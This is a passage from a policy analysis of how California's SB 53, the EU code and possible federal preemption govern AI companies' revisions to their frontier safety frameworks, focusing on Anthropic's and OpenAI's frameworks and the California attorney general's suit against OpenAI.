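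Congress could override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft from June proposed preempting them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). After the midterm elections, Smith expected the mix of state laws to continue for now but thought a federal standard could follow (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

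If Congress overrode the state laws without adopting a similar rule on revisions, companies might no longer have any legal duty in the United States to explain why they changed a framework. A federal power to block models would partly make up for this, because a weak framework does less harm if the government can stop a dangerous release.

### Whether a company may weaken a commitment if it explains itself

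SB 53 generally lets a developer apply a change to its framework before publishing the change, because it allows 30 days to publish the new text and the reasons for it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025 and released its first model under the new standard eight days later. If the Act had been in force then and had covered that policy, Anthropic could have waited another 22 days after the release to publish. Anthropic's own promise to publish changes before they took effect was therefore stricter than the law.

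Under a stricter reading of the Act, the old text might bind a company until the new one appears, because a company must comply with the framework it publishes. The Act doesn't settle which text applies in the meantime.

The law also sets no standard for the justification. A company could write that a safeguard had become too expensive or that its rivals had dropped theirs, and no official would have to agree. The company doesn't have to cite evidence, mark the changes or keep the old version online. It may even redact part of the justification to protect trade secrets or security, though it must describe what it removed, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Clean Water Act, by contrast, lists the grounds on which regulators may loosen a limit.

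The ban on misleading statements is a more useful restriction because it discourages companies from hiding a change, though it doesn't stop them from making one openly. A company that knowingly presents a looser rule as a clarification could be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The ban doesn't cover reasonable statements made in good faith, so it probably wouldn't apply to an honest disagreement about an ambiguous threshold.

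Unlike Anthropic's internal rules on reporting breaches, SB 53 also gives some employees a way to object to an amendment. The Act protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe this, but the company need not have broken its framework. These employees could therefore report a danger created by an amendment even if the board had properly approved it.

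The EU code comes closer to limiting the change itself. A company must keep its framework "at least state-of-the-art" and decide whether the risks from its models are acceptable. If it dropped an effective protection that its peers still used, it might breach the code even if it explained the change well. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and if all the leading companies dropped the same protection, they could argue that the state of the art had changed. The outcome would depend largely on whether the AI Office was willing to disagree with them.

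There is a good argument for California's lighter approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as letting companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices while public bodies check their claims. Lawmakers who fixed the rules too early might lock in bad ones. If the law also made commitments hard to withdraw, companies would probably make fewer of them.

SB 53 already puts some pressure on companies to promise less, because it penalizes them for breaking promises but not for leaving them out. A company that promises "appropriate" security is much harder to catch breaking its promise than one that promises to stop a particular kind of attacker. It also has less need to amend its framework, since it can lower its security and still call the result appropriate. According to Ziosi, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be. That decision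 may have more effect on whether companies quietly weaken their protections than the 30-day deadline does.

### What "material" leaves out

SB 53 doesn't define a material modification, as DLA Piper (2025) points out. In US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a court might adapt that test to people judging a company's safety. Until then, the company makes the first judgment, and if it decides that a change isn't material, it doesn't have to give a reason. Several kinds of change could escape the duty:

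- **Disputed clarifications.** A company can treat an edit as a clarification when some readers see a looser rule, as with Anthropic's April 2026 rewording of "double".
- **Small steps.** If a company lengthened a three-month testing interval by 10% five times, the interval would grow to 4.8 months, though no single step would look important.
- **New interpretations.** A company can start reading a rule differently without editing it.
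- **Changes to supporting documents.** If a framework refers to an internal list of tests, the company can make the tests easier without changing the framework.
- **Other risks.** The Act defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A looser rule on mass persuasion might fall outside this definition.

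The EU code requires a changelog entry for every update, including clarifications and small steps. Under the code, a company could also catch a new interpretation when it checks its adherence, but only if it recognizes that the interpretation might be a breach.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

The duty to explain material changes applies only to a company's legal framework. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework, published on May 28, 2026, as its framework under SB 53. For the EU code, the same document is a public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also remains in use, and the company notes that it "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

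| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risks | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
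| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers for most risks |
| Models covered | Doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds | Models covered by the two laws, mainly those OpenAI has released |
| Who handles changes | The chief executive or a delegate decides, with the Safety Advisory Group's advice | OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process, and two boards or committees see material changes |

The legal document is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It covers manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the framework in 2025, although it sets no tiers for this risk and describes its approach as exploratory. It is also more specific about the process for changes. OpenAI promises to present material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days.

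OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping the documents separate. Its lawyers might want to remove ambitious or experimental promises from a document that exposes the company to penalties. A separate Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI keep such promises and revise them as it learns. But the promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, which the law may not cover.

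The effect on enforcement could be large. Nolan (2026) reported that The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint about OpenAI's coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, alleged that the company had broken SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The complaint relied on the Preparedness Framework, so if someone made the same complaint today, OpenAI could answer that its legal framework is a different document.

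The attorney general could reply, and a court could agree, that SB 53 covers both OpenAI's governance framework and its Preparedness Framework. The law defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that description. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and the governance framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details on who approves releases.

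Outsiders now have to follow both documents, and a change in one may not appear in the other. When OpenAI publishes its rewritten Preparedness Framework, it could raise the Critical threshold for cybersecurity while leaving the almost identical top tier in its governance framework unchanged. SB 53 might then require no justification, even though OpenAI had loosened the threshold it used to decide whether to restrict Astra.

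OpenAI promises to keep the governance framework up to date with its policies for meeting the two laws, but because the document mainly covers released models, the monitoring that OpenAI added to training and testing in August 2026 may never appear in it. Outsiders also can't follow changes to the full version for the EU unless OpenAI includes them in the public summary.

### Enforcement so far

No company appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, but California has pursued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The state opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on November 16.

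Boone reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and of making deceptive promises about safety. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

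Public nuisance and deception are older and broader legal grounds than SB 53, which leaves other remedies in place. If the court accepts the deception claim, promises in the Preparedness Framework could have legal consequences even if that document isn't OpenAI's framework under SB 53. A court order could also force OpenAI to change its practices, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

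A ruling against OpenAI could affect how every company revises its framework. Ignoring a promise that is still in the text would become riskier than openly withdrawing it. Companies would have a stronger reason to keep their frameworks accurate, but they could do that by either keeping their promises or weakening them.
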